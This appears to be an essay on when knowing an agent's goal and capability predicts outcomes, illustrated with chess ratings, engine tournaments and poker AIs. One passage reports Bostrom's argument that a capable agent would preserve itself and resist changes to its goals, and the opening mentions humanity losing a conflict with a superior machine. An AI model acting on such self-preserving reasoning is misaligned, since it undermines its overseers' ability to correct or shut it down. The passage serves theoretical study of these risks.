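# When knowing an agent's goal and capability lets you predict the result of its actions

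## The inference and the conditions it depends on

People can often predict how something will end without knowing how it will get there. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that the world champion will beat a club player without knowing what the champion will play on move twelve. The prediction depends on knowing what the champion is trying to do and how good the champion is at it. People reason the same way when they bet on sport, choose an expensive lawyer or form expectations about wars. Some also use this reasoning to argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a machine far more capable than any person, even though nobody can say what the machine would do.

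This inference sometimes goes badly wrong. Favourites lose, and capable people turn out to have been working on something their employer didn't intend. So it matters exactly which conditions the inference depends on.

### Two examples from 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, set out the inference in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and asks what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is the better player. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two men apart by their moves. He can only predict that either man will play the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he predicts the same move for both.

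His belief is about the final position. Every position that can end the game is a win for Kasparov, a draw, or a win for Mr. G, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on the wins for Kasparov. We can call the set of end states that achieve the goal the *outcome class*. Here it contains a vast number of positions, and nobody could say which of them will come up, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would still prove the forecast false.

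In the other example, a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each junction. But the visitor is sure before getting in that the car will reach the airport, and would be just as sure if the friend lived in another district and every turn were different.

Yudkowsky reasonably finds this strange from a scientific point of view. We normally predict where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and working forward, but the visitor does not even need to know where the drive begins. Some problems do allow a shortcut past the intermediate steps. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, anyone can name its face after a hundred minutes without going through the hundred turns. But the same shortcut also gives the face after thirty-seven minutes, whereas the visitor's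 model gives only the last state of the drive.

### Why the moves stay hidden and the result does not

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story similar to one he had long planned, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, opens with this anecdote. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

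According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. For example, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. An amateur cannot play that well, so an amateur cannot predict Deep Blue's every move. The restriction to complicated domains is necessary because an ordinary adult already knows the best replies in tic-tac-toe, so no better player exists whose moves could surprise them.

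A reader commenting on that entry rightly objects that somebody could, in theory, work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and get every move exactly. But this would take far too long to be practical, and the principle concerns prediction without machine aid. So the obstacle is how much calculation the predictor can do in the time available.

The argument doesn't rule out predicting the result of the game, because knowing that Deep Blue will win, unlike knowing its next move, doesn't give the amateur a move to play. The stronger a program seems, the less sure a weaker player can be of its next move and the more sure that it will eventually win. Arbital calls this state *Vingean uncertainty*.

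In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns the point about moves into an impossibility proof. He argues that if a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The proof covers only specific actions, and only prediction that is both precise and consistent. It doesn't rule out guessing the routine decisions and missing the decisive ones. Yampolskiy accepts that results can sometimes be predicted. He writes that Deep Blue's developers could not say what it would do on each turn, but could say that it would try to win, and it did win. He extends the remark to IBM's quiz program Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero.

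### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An amateur can be sure that Deep Blue will win while being unsure of every move it will make, though this can look like a contradiction. Arbital uses a second, imaginary opponent to explain where the amateur's confidence comes from.

In each position, the amateur writes down a probability for every legal move that Deep Blue might make. With twenty legal moves and no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, the amateur can give each 5 per cent and still be *well calibrated*, because moves rated at 5 per cent will be played 5 per cent of the time. Most amateurs could do somewhat better by giving lower probabilities to moves that look silly. A program called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random, using exactly the amateur's probabilities.

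In any position, the amateur makes the same forecast of the next move for both opponents, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose the opponent sacrifices its queen, a move to which the amateur had given a probability of 2 per cent. Deep Blue plays only the move that its search rates highest. If the opponent is Deep Blue, then its search gave the sacrifice a higher chance of winning than every other legal move, including the one that the amateur had thought best. So the sacrifice is probably much better than it looked, and the amateur's position is worse than it seemed. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using the amateur's own probabilities, so its choice is no evidence of a move's quality. If the opponent is RandomBlue, the amateur still has reason to think the sacrifice is bad and should win sooner than expected.

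Some invented figures show how the same probabilities can go with opposite expectations. Suppose that in every position the amateur assigns a total probability of 10 per cent to moves that in fact lose a piece, because the amateur cannot tell which moves those are. RandomBlue will then lose a piece about once in ten moves, and will get through forty moves without such a blunder only about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 40). The amateur believes that Deep Blue hardly ever blunders, but that belief cannot be included in the move probabilities until somebody works out which moves are blunders, a chess calculation the amateur cannot do.

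A reasoner with unlimited computing power could never be in this position. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it. The opponent's chance of winning is the sum of these products over all the games it wins. Identical move probabilities give identical chances of winning, so a reasoner who expected Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose would have to assign them different move probabilities. The amateur can hold both expectations only because nobody can calculate the probabilities of all possible chess games. The amateur's knowledge of the goal and the margin is about the game as a whole, and the amateur cannot break it down into moves.

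The same comparison deals with the objection that the chess case may be nothing special, since coins and pinball machines have no goals but also have unpredictable steps and predictable results. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but a thousand tosses will give between 450 and 550 heads with a probability above 99 per cent. A pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom, even though its path off the bumpers is unpredictable. Yampolskiy compares the two kinds of case, remarking that people predict ordinary physical processes without following the atoms, much as they predict an intelligent system without following its steps.

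But in the coin's case, the result *follows from* the step probabilities. The forecast needs only the one-half chance of heads on each toss and the number of tosses, a thousand. The pinball forecast likewise needs only the chance of left or right at each bumper and the slope of the table. Arbital replaced each of Deep Blue's moves with a lottery that had the same probabilities, which changes the expected winner. The same replacement leaves the coin forecast unchanged, because the result is just another coin.

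The friend will also take another route if the airport road is closed, because the friend's actions depend on the result they are meant to bring about. The ball will not change course to reach the hole if someone moves it to the top of the table. Adjusting actions to reach a result does not require great intelligence. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Yudkowsky therefore thinks "intelligence" is too narrow a word for what makes such forecasts possible and prefers "optimization process", which also includes natural selection.

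### The inference and its five conditions

Let *G* be the agent's goal, *O*(*G*) the outcome class that belongs to it, and *s* the state in which things end. The inference is then:

If the agent pursues *G* with a sufficient capability margin, the probability that *s* lies in *O*(*G*) is high.

The inference does not include any of the agent's actions. The *capability margin* is how much better the agent is than its opponents at the contest. On the drive to the airport, where there is no opponent, the margin is relative to the difficulty of the route. If a "sufficient" margin meant one large enough to win, the inference would be true by definition and would predict nothing. The size of the margin therefore has to be estimated from evidence other than the result being forecast, such as earlier games, which in chess the Elo rating sums up in a single number.

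In Yudkowsky's example, a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend must be able to count on the friend wanting them to catch the flight, planning well enough, and knowing the city. The last condition depends on the city as well as the friend, but the passenger doesn't need to know the streets to rely on it. If we trace the drive from the friend's intention to the car's arrival and ask what could go wrong at each point, we find a few more requirements, which gives a list of five.

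The forecaster has to know the agent's *effective goal*, which is what its behaviour actually steers towards. This may differ from the *stated goal*, which is the one that designers, instructions or officials name. For example, a visitor to a city with two airports asks a friend for a ride to "the airport", and the friend heads for the one they always fly from. If the visitor needs the other airport, a more skilled driver will just get them to the wrong place sooner.

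The agent has to keep pursuing that goal. Suppose the school calls about a sick child halfway through the drive, and the friend turns the car around. The visitor's prediction then fails, even though the visitor was right about what the friend wanted when they set out.

The goal has to be reachable. If the flight closes in ten minutes and the airport is forty minutes away, even the most skilled driver will miss it. In tic-tac-toe, correct play by both sides leads to a draw, so a genius cannot expect to beat a careful ten-year-old. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses the game as an example of a domain in which more ability soon stops helping. It also mentions problems with one good solution and nothing nearby that hints at where it is, such as guessing a long random password. Whether a goal is reachable also depends on what the agent is able and allowed to do. The same entry notes that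 a tic-tac-toe player who may act outside the grid can distract or bribe the opponent, which could make a win reachable.

The agent must be sufficiently more capable than the task requires. A friend who moved to the city last week may want to help and plan sensibly, but still take the wrong exit because they don't know the roads well.

Finally, the inference depends on a definite *success criterion*, a test that decides whether an end state falls in the outcome class. "Take me to the airport" provides such a test, but "Show me the best of the city" leaves open what counts as success. If the friend thinks the day went perfectly and the visitor hated it, a forecast that the friend would succeed is neither true nor false.

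The rules of chess supply much of this, so Yudkowsky can say he knows Kasparov's goal, though he is careful to limit that claim to what happens on the board. Even there, a player may not be trying to win the game. A champion who needs half a point to win a tournament may take an early draw against a much weaker opponent. A forecaster who assumed the champion's goal was to win the game, not the tournament, would get the result wrong even if they were right about everything else.

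A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five conditions, with independent doubts about each, is only about 59 per cent sure that all of them hold (0.9 to the power of 5). Even if success were certain whenever they all hold, the inference could contribute at most 59 percentage points to the probability of the event. The event may be more likely than that for other reasons. For example, the visitor whose friend has turned back for a sick child can still take a taxi to the airport. The forecast would then be right by luck, because the visitor got there without the friend.

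### How much the forecast says

Knowing an agent's goal lets you predict that the goal will be reached, but nothing more specific. You can predict that Kasparov will win because he wants to win, but not that he will win in under thirty moves, unless he has some reason to care about the length of the game. The visitor can count on reaching the airport in time for the flight, since that is part of what the friend wants, but can't predict the route, how much petrol will be left in the tank or whether the friend will break the speed limit. Whether the friend speeds can matter a great deal. Yampolskiy points out that countless paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. You can therefore predict the end state correctly without knowing whether the path to it will be safe.

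When predicting something the goal covers, a forecaster can make the prediction safer by making it less specific. A class of outcomes is at least as probable as any class it contains. "Kasparov will not lose" covers draws as well as wins, so it is a safer prediction than "Kasparov will win", but it is also less informative. For someone who knows nothing about the players and gives a win, a draw and a loss one third each, "Kasparov will win" rules out two thirds of the probability, "Kasparov will not lose" rules out one third, and "The game will end in a legal position" rules out none.

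Forecasts about people and institutions easily become too vague to test, because the goals involved are loosely defined. "The company will do well" is compatible with almost anything that happens to the company. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the same complaint about astrology in *True Believers* (1981), where he argues that horoscopes come true either by luck or because they are worded so vaguely that almost any event would confirm them. A forecast based on a goal deserves credit only if someone could have said beforehand which end states would refute it.

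### Where knowledge of the goal comes from

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The first is to work from its physical state and the laws of nature, which is hopeless in practice. The second is to work from its program and assume that the machine runs as designed, but by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way. The third, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, is to assume that the machine is rational and has certain information and goals, and then work out the most rational move.

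Dennett wanted to predict the computer's moves themselves, and he lists the ways such a prediction can fail. The predictor may be wrong about the computer's information or goals. There may be no single best move. Or the predictor may be worse than the computer at finding the best move, which is the obstacle Vinge's Principle describes.

In *True Believers*, Dennett shifted his emphasis from predicting single moves to making coarse forecasts. Nobody can predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but one may be very confident that the politician will side with the unions. Dennett considers this neutrality about details a strength because it lets us chain predictions over long sequences of events that no physicist could compute.

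Dennett's best illustration closely resembles the airport drive. A Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle competes with an Earthling at prediction. They listen as Mrs. Gardner takes a call from someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the driveway within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and every use of the brakes, including the one that prevents a collision five miles away. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

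Dennett's example requires only a competent driver, while Yudkowsky's chess examples add an opponent and a difference in strength. In the chess examples, a surprising move by the stronger side makes the forecast more secure. Both writers' predictions depend on getting the goal right, and capability alone does not reveal it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to count grains of sand. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives at least three other grounds for predicting how a superintelligent agent will behave.

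One basis for predicting what an agent will do is the competence of its designers. Bostrom argues that if they can build the agent so that it stably pursues the goal they chose, then someone who knows their intentions can predict something about the agent before it exists. Deep Blue is the easy case. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky describes its programmers looking at how the program searched through possible continuations and concluding that it was "trying to win", without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov. Bostrom's argument assumes both that the designers succeed in giving the agent the goal and that the goal doesn't change afterward, which are two of the five conditions.

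Inheritance is another ground for predicting an agent's motives. A digital mind copied in detail from a human brain might keep that person's motives. Bostrom urges caution because the copying, or later changes that make the mind more intelligent, could corrupt them.

The remaining ground for prediction doesn't require knowing the agent's final goal. Some means are useful for nearly any end, and Bostrom calls the reasons for seeking them *convergent instrumental reasons*. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. For similar reasons, it will tend to protect its present goals from being changed. These predictions improve as the agent becomes more intelligent, because it is more likely to recognise what would help it. Arbital gives a more extreme example of reasoning without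 knowing the final goal, in which someone comes across a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could work out that it moves energy efficiently, and conclude that it serves some purpose, without any idea what the aliens wanted.

Instrumental reasons alone let someone predict that an agent will try to keep running, but not what it will do with the time. Whether it succeeds still depends on margin and reachability. The tendency to protect one's goals also has exceptions, several of which Bostrom lists. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals to become a partner whose promises others can trust.

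People mostly learn what someone wants by watching what that person has brought about so far. Arbital also allows for this. If a short description fits the consequences of an agent's past actions, that description may be the agent's goal, and one can expect more consequences that fit it. But a determined observer can find a fitting goal for anything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which we are to suppose believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that desire would not move, and the lectern does not move. The prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to match. A goal inferred from past behaviour is useful only once it has predicted behaviour that the observer had not yet seen.

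## Chess from an equal start: how a rating gap becomes a forecast

The rules of tournament chess define winning, and almost everyone who enters is trying to win, so nobody has to infer a player's goal from past behaviour. A game lasts a few hours, which gives a player little time to change goals, and an arbiter can settle any dispute about the result. Both sides start with the same pieces, and either can win if the other makes a big enough mistake. The remaining condition, the capability margin, is usually the hardest of the five to check, but in chess the gap between the players' ratings provides an estimate of it.

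### From a rating gap to an expected score

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for American chess in the 1950s, and FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1971. The computer scientist and International Master Kenneth Regan gives the usual formula in a lecture, *Chess and Informatics* (2017). It turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the stronger player is *D* points ahead, that player's

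expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The stronger player's expected score is therefore 1/1.56, or 0.64. For a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91.

Under this formula, the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's is 10^(*D*/400), so every 400 points added to the rating gap multiplies the ratio by ten.

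| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,750 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 |

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, is rated 1,750 points above a player rated about 1050, which is just above the level Regan gives for a beginner at tournaments. The weaker player can expect to score one point in roughly 24,000 games. That point could come from two draws, so the chance of winning any one game is even lower.

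### Human and engine ratings

Carlsen led the FIDE list of December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. Under the formula, a 12-point lead gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.52, which barely helps predict the result of a single game against Caruana.

Chess programs, or *engines*, have much higher ratings. CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines against each other, publishes several rating lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates the engine Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Both lists cover variants of chess that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. Only differences within a list enter the formula, so a tester could add 500 points to every engine on a list without changing any forecast. The 264-point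 difference between the lists therefore doesn't mean that Stockfish plays one variant better than the other.

For the same reason, nobody can compare Carlsen with Stockfish by subtracting one rating from the other. That would give Carlsen one point in about 1,670 games on the first list and one in about 370 on the second, but both figures are meaningless because he has not played either list's opponents. Engine lists also disagree with each other. *Which is more realistic in human terms, CCRL or CEGT?*, a post on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, puts CCRL's ratings for engines of roughly strong amateur level 200 to 250 points above those of another testing group, and attributes the difference to the statistical programs that the two groups use.

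The evidence that engines are stronger than people comes from games between them. Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5. In 2006 the engine Deep Fritz 10 beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, although Kramnik could look at the engine's prepared openings during the game and had practised against a copy for months. *CCRL scaling versus human player*, another TalkChess post, argues from such matches that an engine rated only 2700 on CCRL's scale would be rated above 2800 on FIDE's. Engines have improved a great deal since 2006, so they are clearly stronger than people, but the size of the gap in rating points is uncertain.

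### Why the formula is least reliable at very large gaps

The formula assumes that ratios multiply. If A outscores B by ten to one, and B outscores C by ten to one, then A should outscore C by a hundred to one. Testers rarely check this directly, because A and C would have to play many games to produce a single surprising result. CCRL tells its testers to avoid pairing engines about 400 points apart. Forecasts for gaps of 1,000 points or more are therefore based mostly on chains of smaller gaps.

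A small error in each link grows quickly along such a chain. If the true ratio for 400 points were 8 or 12 to one instead of 10, the stronger player's expected score would be 0.89 or 0.92 instead of 0.91, and a hundred games could easily fail to show the difference. Across 1,750 points, the same error would change the weaker player's forecast from one point in 24,000 games to one in about 9,000 or 53,000.

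Accidents also matter more than skill at these odds. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the engine Leela ran out of time and lost a drawn position. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) attributes this to a probable bug. Human players fall ill or miss the start of a game. If a champion lost one game in a thousand for such reasons, an opponent rated 1,750 points lower would score at least 24 times as much as the formula predicts. Playing enough games to test the prediction is impractical, because under the formula the weaker player would need 240 years at a hundred games a year to reach one expected point. The formula still correctly identifies the stronger player as the overwhelming favourite, but its exact odds are unreliable at this rating gap.

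### Expected score is not the chance of winning

An expected score of 0.64 would mean a 64 per cent chance of winning if chess had no draws, but a draw counts as half a point. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 27,000 fast games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other strong engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, for a score of 64.0 per cent, which is what the formula gives for a lead of 100 points. A forecast that Stockfish would win would have been right in only 33 per cent of the games, while a forecast that it would not lose would have been right in 95 per cent.

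The number of draws in TCEC's 100-game finals, called Superfinals, has varied widely. In Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026, Stockfish won 41 games, the newer engine Reckless won 23, and 36 were drawn, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Season 28 had 43 draws and Season 27 had 47, while two seasons that ended in 2019 had 81 each.

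Results changed between 2019 and 2026 because the organisers changed the openings they assign, not because the engines got worse. They now prefer openings that already favour one side, because balanced ones produced too many draws. In Season 27 the engines had almost no freedom in the opening, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), and played each opening twice, swapping colours so that each engine got the better side once. A single game in a recent Superfinal is therefore a poor example of chess from an equal start, though the pair of games is a fair contest.

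Correspondence chess better shows what happens from the normal starting position. Players have days for each move and may consult engines. The 33rd world championship final of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counts 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins came about because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died suddenly, and the ten players who got them shared the title. The 34th final began in December 2024. By 23 August 2026 the players had finished 54 per cent of its games, and Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports that all of them were draws.

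Correspondence finals used to have clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Decisive games have also become rarer in ordinary world championship matches. In 1886, 75 per cent of the 20 games between Wilhelm Steinitz and Johannes Zukertort had a winner, compared with under 25 per cent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes the change to skill, since modern players make far fewer mistakes. In 2018 Carlsen and Caruana drew all twelve of their slow games, and Carlsen kept his title by winning a play-off at a faster speed.

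The stronger player's chance of winning depends on how often the weaker one makes losing mistakes. If both players improve enormously, they may therefore find it harder to beat each other.

### The ceiling on skill

In checkers, as in tic-tac-toe, correct play guarantees at least a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced a proof of this in 2007, although checkers is a far harder game, with about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Better checkers players still beat people who make mistakes, but no one, however capable, can beat a player who follows the drawing strategy from the proof.

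The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied this question for chess in 1913. His result, in its modern form, covers two-player games that must end, involve no chance and have no hidden information. It implies that in chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both sides can force at least a draw.

The usual proof works backwards. We first label every position that ends the game as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Then we label the positions one move earlier. If it is White's turn and some move leads to a win for White, the position is a win for White. If no move does that but some move leads to a draw, the position is a draw. Otherwise it is a win for Black. When it is Black's turn, we swap the colours. The rules end every game eventually, so by repeating these steps we must reach the starting position and label it too.

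The proof shows that the starting position has one of the three labels, but not which one. Carrying out the procedure would take far too much computation, so, as *The future of chess* notes, nobody has yet determined the answer. Researchers have carried it out for positions with only a few pieces left and stored the answers in tables. In TCEC's Season 27 final, 34 per cent of the games ended with the result taken from such tables, since no amount of skill could have improved on it.

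Most experts expect that chess is a draw with perfect play. Steinitz wrote that experts already accepted this in his day, and the correspondence finals fit it well, though a long run of draws between fallible players does not prove it. If the experts are right, a perfect player could always avoid losing from the starting position, but could win only if the opponent made a mistake.

The theorem doesn't forecast results for players who make mistakes. In the third game of the 2026 final of Freestyle chess, a variant with a shuffled back row, Carlsen beat Caruana from what FIDE (2026) calls a "dead lost position". Caruana would have won with perfect play. A strong player's advantage often comes from setting problems that a particular opponent will fail to solve, and Zermelo's labels are the same for an easy draw and one that almost nobody could find.

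The ceiling also limits what a rating can measure. In 2017 Regan tentatively guessed that perfect play might correspond to 3400 or 3500. Some lists now rate engines higher than that, but they use other scales, so they don't disprove his guess. If a perfect engine drew every game against a very good one, its expected score against that engine would be 0.5, and the formula would give the two equal ratings. The perfect engine might still beat weaker engines more often, and then no single rating could describe its results against both the very good engine and the weaker ones. Something like this may have happened in TCEC's Season 29. A user in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) pointed out that Leela had scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in the qualifying division, yet Reckless reached the final. Another user replied, sensibly, that the division had too few games for that score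 to be good evidence.

### Forecasting from the record alone

So far the forecasts have used only ratings, and ratings come from past results. After each event, a federation compares a player's actual score with the sum of the expected scores and corrects the rating:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

*K* is a factor that the federation sets, such as 10 for established players and 40 for newcomers. Suppose an established player draws with someone rated 400 points higher. The player's expected score was 0.09 and the actual score was 0.5, so the player gains 10 × (0.5 − 0.09), or about 4 points.

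This calculation doesn't use the rules of chess, so a clerk who had never seen a chessboard could keep the ratings, apply the formula and make the same forecasts as a grandmaster using the same method. The formula can also be applied to other sports. Before the 2017 basketball championship series, the website FiveThirtyEight rated Golden State at 1850 and Cleveland at 1691, which gave Cleveland a 28.6 per cent chance of winning each game under the formula.

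Much of the chess forecast is induction from past results, which seriously challenges the idea that the prediction comes from knowing a player's goal. Stockfish scored between 52 and 58.5 points out of 100 in each of the six Superfinals before 2026, so someone who knew only those totals could have predicted another narrow win. One user in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* recalls predicting 60–40 after the first 20 games, and the match ended 59–41.

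A record can also be out of date. FIDE (2026) reported in September that the Indian player Modipalli Deekshitha had gained 297 points in a single list, reaching 2454. Her expected score against an opponent rated 2454 rose from 0.15 to 0.50 when that list came out, though she cannot have improved that much overnight.

Someone who knows the goal of chess can also rate players by their moves. The clerk could not do this, because judging a move requires knowing what it is supposed to achieve. ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) calculates ratings from an analysis of each move. In November 2026 it ranked Denis Lazavik eighth in the world and Caruana ninth, although Caruana's Elo rating was 148 points higher. The Elo ratings give Caruana an expected score of 0.70 against Lazavik. The XPAR ratings give him 0.47, if a point on that scale is worth the same as an Elo point. The margins of error overlap,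 and only later games could show which method forecasts better.

### What knowledge of the goal adds

Most serious games soon reach a position that neither player has seen before, so there are no earlier results from that position. The players' past results still help forecast the game because they have the same goal in every position, which is to win or at least draw. If a player began losing on purpose to qualify for a section with weaker opponents and a cash prize, the old results would stop being a guide. The clerk would find out only as the losses came in, while someone who learned of the prize could change the forecast before the first game.

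A clerk who forecasts only from ratings can't predict how a newcomer who has never played a rated game would do against Magnus Carlsen, except perhaps from how newcomers usually score. A spectator who understands the aim of the game can watch the newcomer leave a queen unprotected twice in ten moves and conclude that Carlsen would win easily.

The difference is clearest when the rules change. Freestyle chess makes much of a professional's memorised opening knowledge useless, and a record of ordinary games contains no games of it. But the aim is still checkmate and the pieces move the same way, so most of what makes a player strong should still help. The results broadly support this. ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* describes the 2026 final as a meeting of the world's numbers one and three, and Carlsen won it. He had failed to win the earlier version of the title in 2019 and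 2022, losing matches to Wesley So and Ian Nepomniachtchi, who are also elite players in ordinary chess. So the forecast that elite players would do well held up better than the forecast that the best of them would win. Engines show the same pattern. Stockfish and Reckless, the 2026 TCEC finalists, take the top two places on both of Banks's shuffled-start lists.

This is partly induction too, because people have seen skill carry over from one chess variant to another before. Knowing the goal helps a forecaster work out which experience still applies after a change, but it doesn't replace that experience.

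Some play-offs count a draw as a win for Black. A forecast that Black will succeed may then be safe even if it would have been too confident under the usual rules. In Schröder's 27,000 games, Stockfish would have succeeded 95 per cent of the time if draws had counted as wins, and 33 per cent if they had counted as losses. Neither percentage can be calculated from its expected score of 0.64 alone. Both are only first estimates, because players would take different risks under the new rule.

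Suppose the organisers reverse the aim, so that the player whose king gets checkmated wins. Anyone who knew about the change would expect Carlsen to try to get his own king checkmated. A clerk who had recorded only which player delivered checkmate would go on predicting that Carlsen would deliver it. Carlsen earned his 2804 points in ordinary chess, so a forecaster would need to see some games under the new rule before judging how much better he would be at it than other people.

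## Poker: how small an edge can be and still predict the winner

Poker has fixed rules and the goal is to win chips, so the players' aims are about as easy to know as in chess. The result is harder to predict because it also depends on the cards. A strong chess player loses to a beginner only by making a bad mistake, but a strong poker player can make the right decisions all evening and still lose to a beginner who gets better cards. Even if everyone at the table knows who the best player is, they may have little idea who will be ahead at the end of the night.

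Most recent poker research uses no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, combines them with up to five shared cards on the table, and may bet any amount up to all of their chips. Players often count winnings in *big blinds*. The big blind is a bet of fixed size that one player must make at the start of each hand. A player's *edge* is the average number of big blinds they win per 100 hands against a given set of opponents.

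### From an edge to a chance of being ahead

Call the edge *E*, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the result over 100 hands, which measures how far a typical result falls from the average. After *n* blocks of 100 hands, the player's average total is *E* × *n*. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total grows more slowly, as *σ* × √*n*. Dividing the first by the second gives

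*z* = *E* × √*n* / *σ*

*z* is the number of standard deviations by which the expected total exceeds zero. Over many hands the total roughly follows a bell curve, so *z* determines the chance of being ahead. That chance is 50 per cent when *z* is 0, 84 per cent when *z* is 1 and 95 per cent when *z* is 1.645.

The table uses assumed figures, an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands and a standard deviation of 100.

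| Hands | Expected winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 84% |
| 108,000 | 5,400 | 3,290 | 95% |

After 100 hands, the better player has a 52 per cent chance of being ahead, about the same as the expected score that the Elo formula gives Carlsen in one game against Caruana. That chance reaches 95 per cent after about 108,000 hands. At 40 seconds a hand, that is 1,200 hours, or thirty working weeks. A player with half the edge would need four times as many hands.

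The table is for a forecaster who already knows the edge. Someone trying to estimate it from results needs more hands. After 108,000 hands, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the better player in the example will have won less than the expected 5,400 big blinds, which is too little to pass the usual 5 per cent test for ruling out luck. The two would have to play about 433,000 hands for the better player to have a 95 per cent chance of passing.

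### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017 Brown and Sandholm's poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game and shared a prize pool of $200,000. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. If the hands were independent, luck would produce such a result with a probability of 0.0002.

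The hands weren't quite independent, because both sides adapted. Each night, Libratus worked out better replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most that day. Brown and Sandholm therefore offer the probability only as a rough guide, but they call the win unambiguous. Libratus also beat each of the four players individually.

That probability implies a standard deviation of about 140 big blinds per 100 hands. If Libratus's true edge was the 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands that it won, it had only a 54 per cent chance of being ahead after any given 100 hands and a 63 per cent chance after 1,000, so a spectator who watched for an hour could easily have seen it losing.

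Two years later Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus, a program for the six-player game, and reported the results in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days, facing five professionals each day from a pool of thirteen, all of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5 (the typical amount by which luck shifts such an average). Facebook AI, which helped to develop the program, wrote that professionals regard this as a decisive margin. It is almost exactly the edge assumed in the table, where the better player has only a 69 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands.

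Pluribus's developers could reach a conclusion so soon because they used a method called AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the score. Suppose a program gets a pair of aces, estimated to be worth 8 big blinds more than an average hand. AIVAT subtracts 8 big blinds from the program's result for that hand, and it adds to the result when the program gets bad cards. These corrections average zero over all possible deals, so they don't favour either side, even if the estimates are poor.

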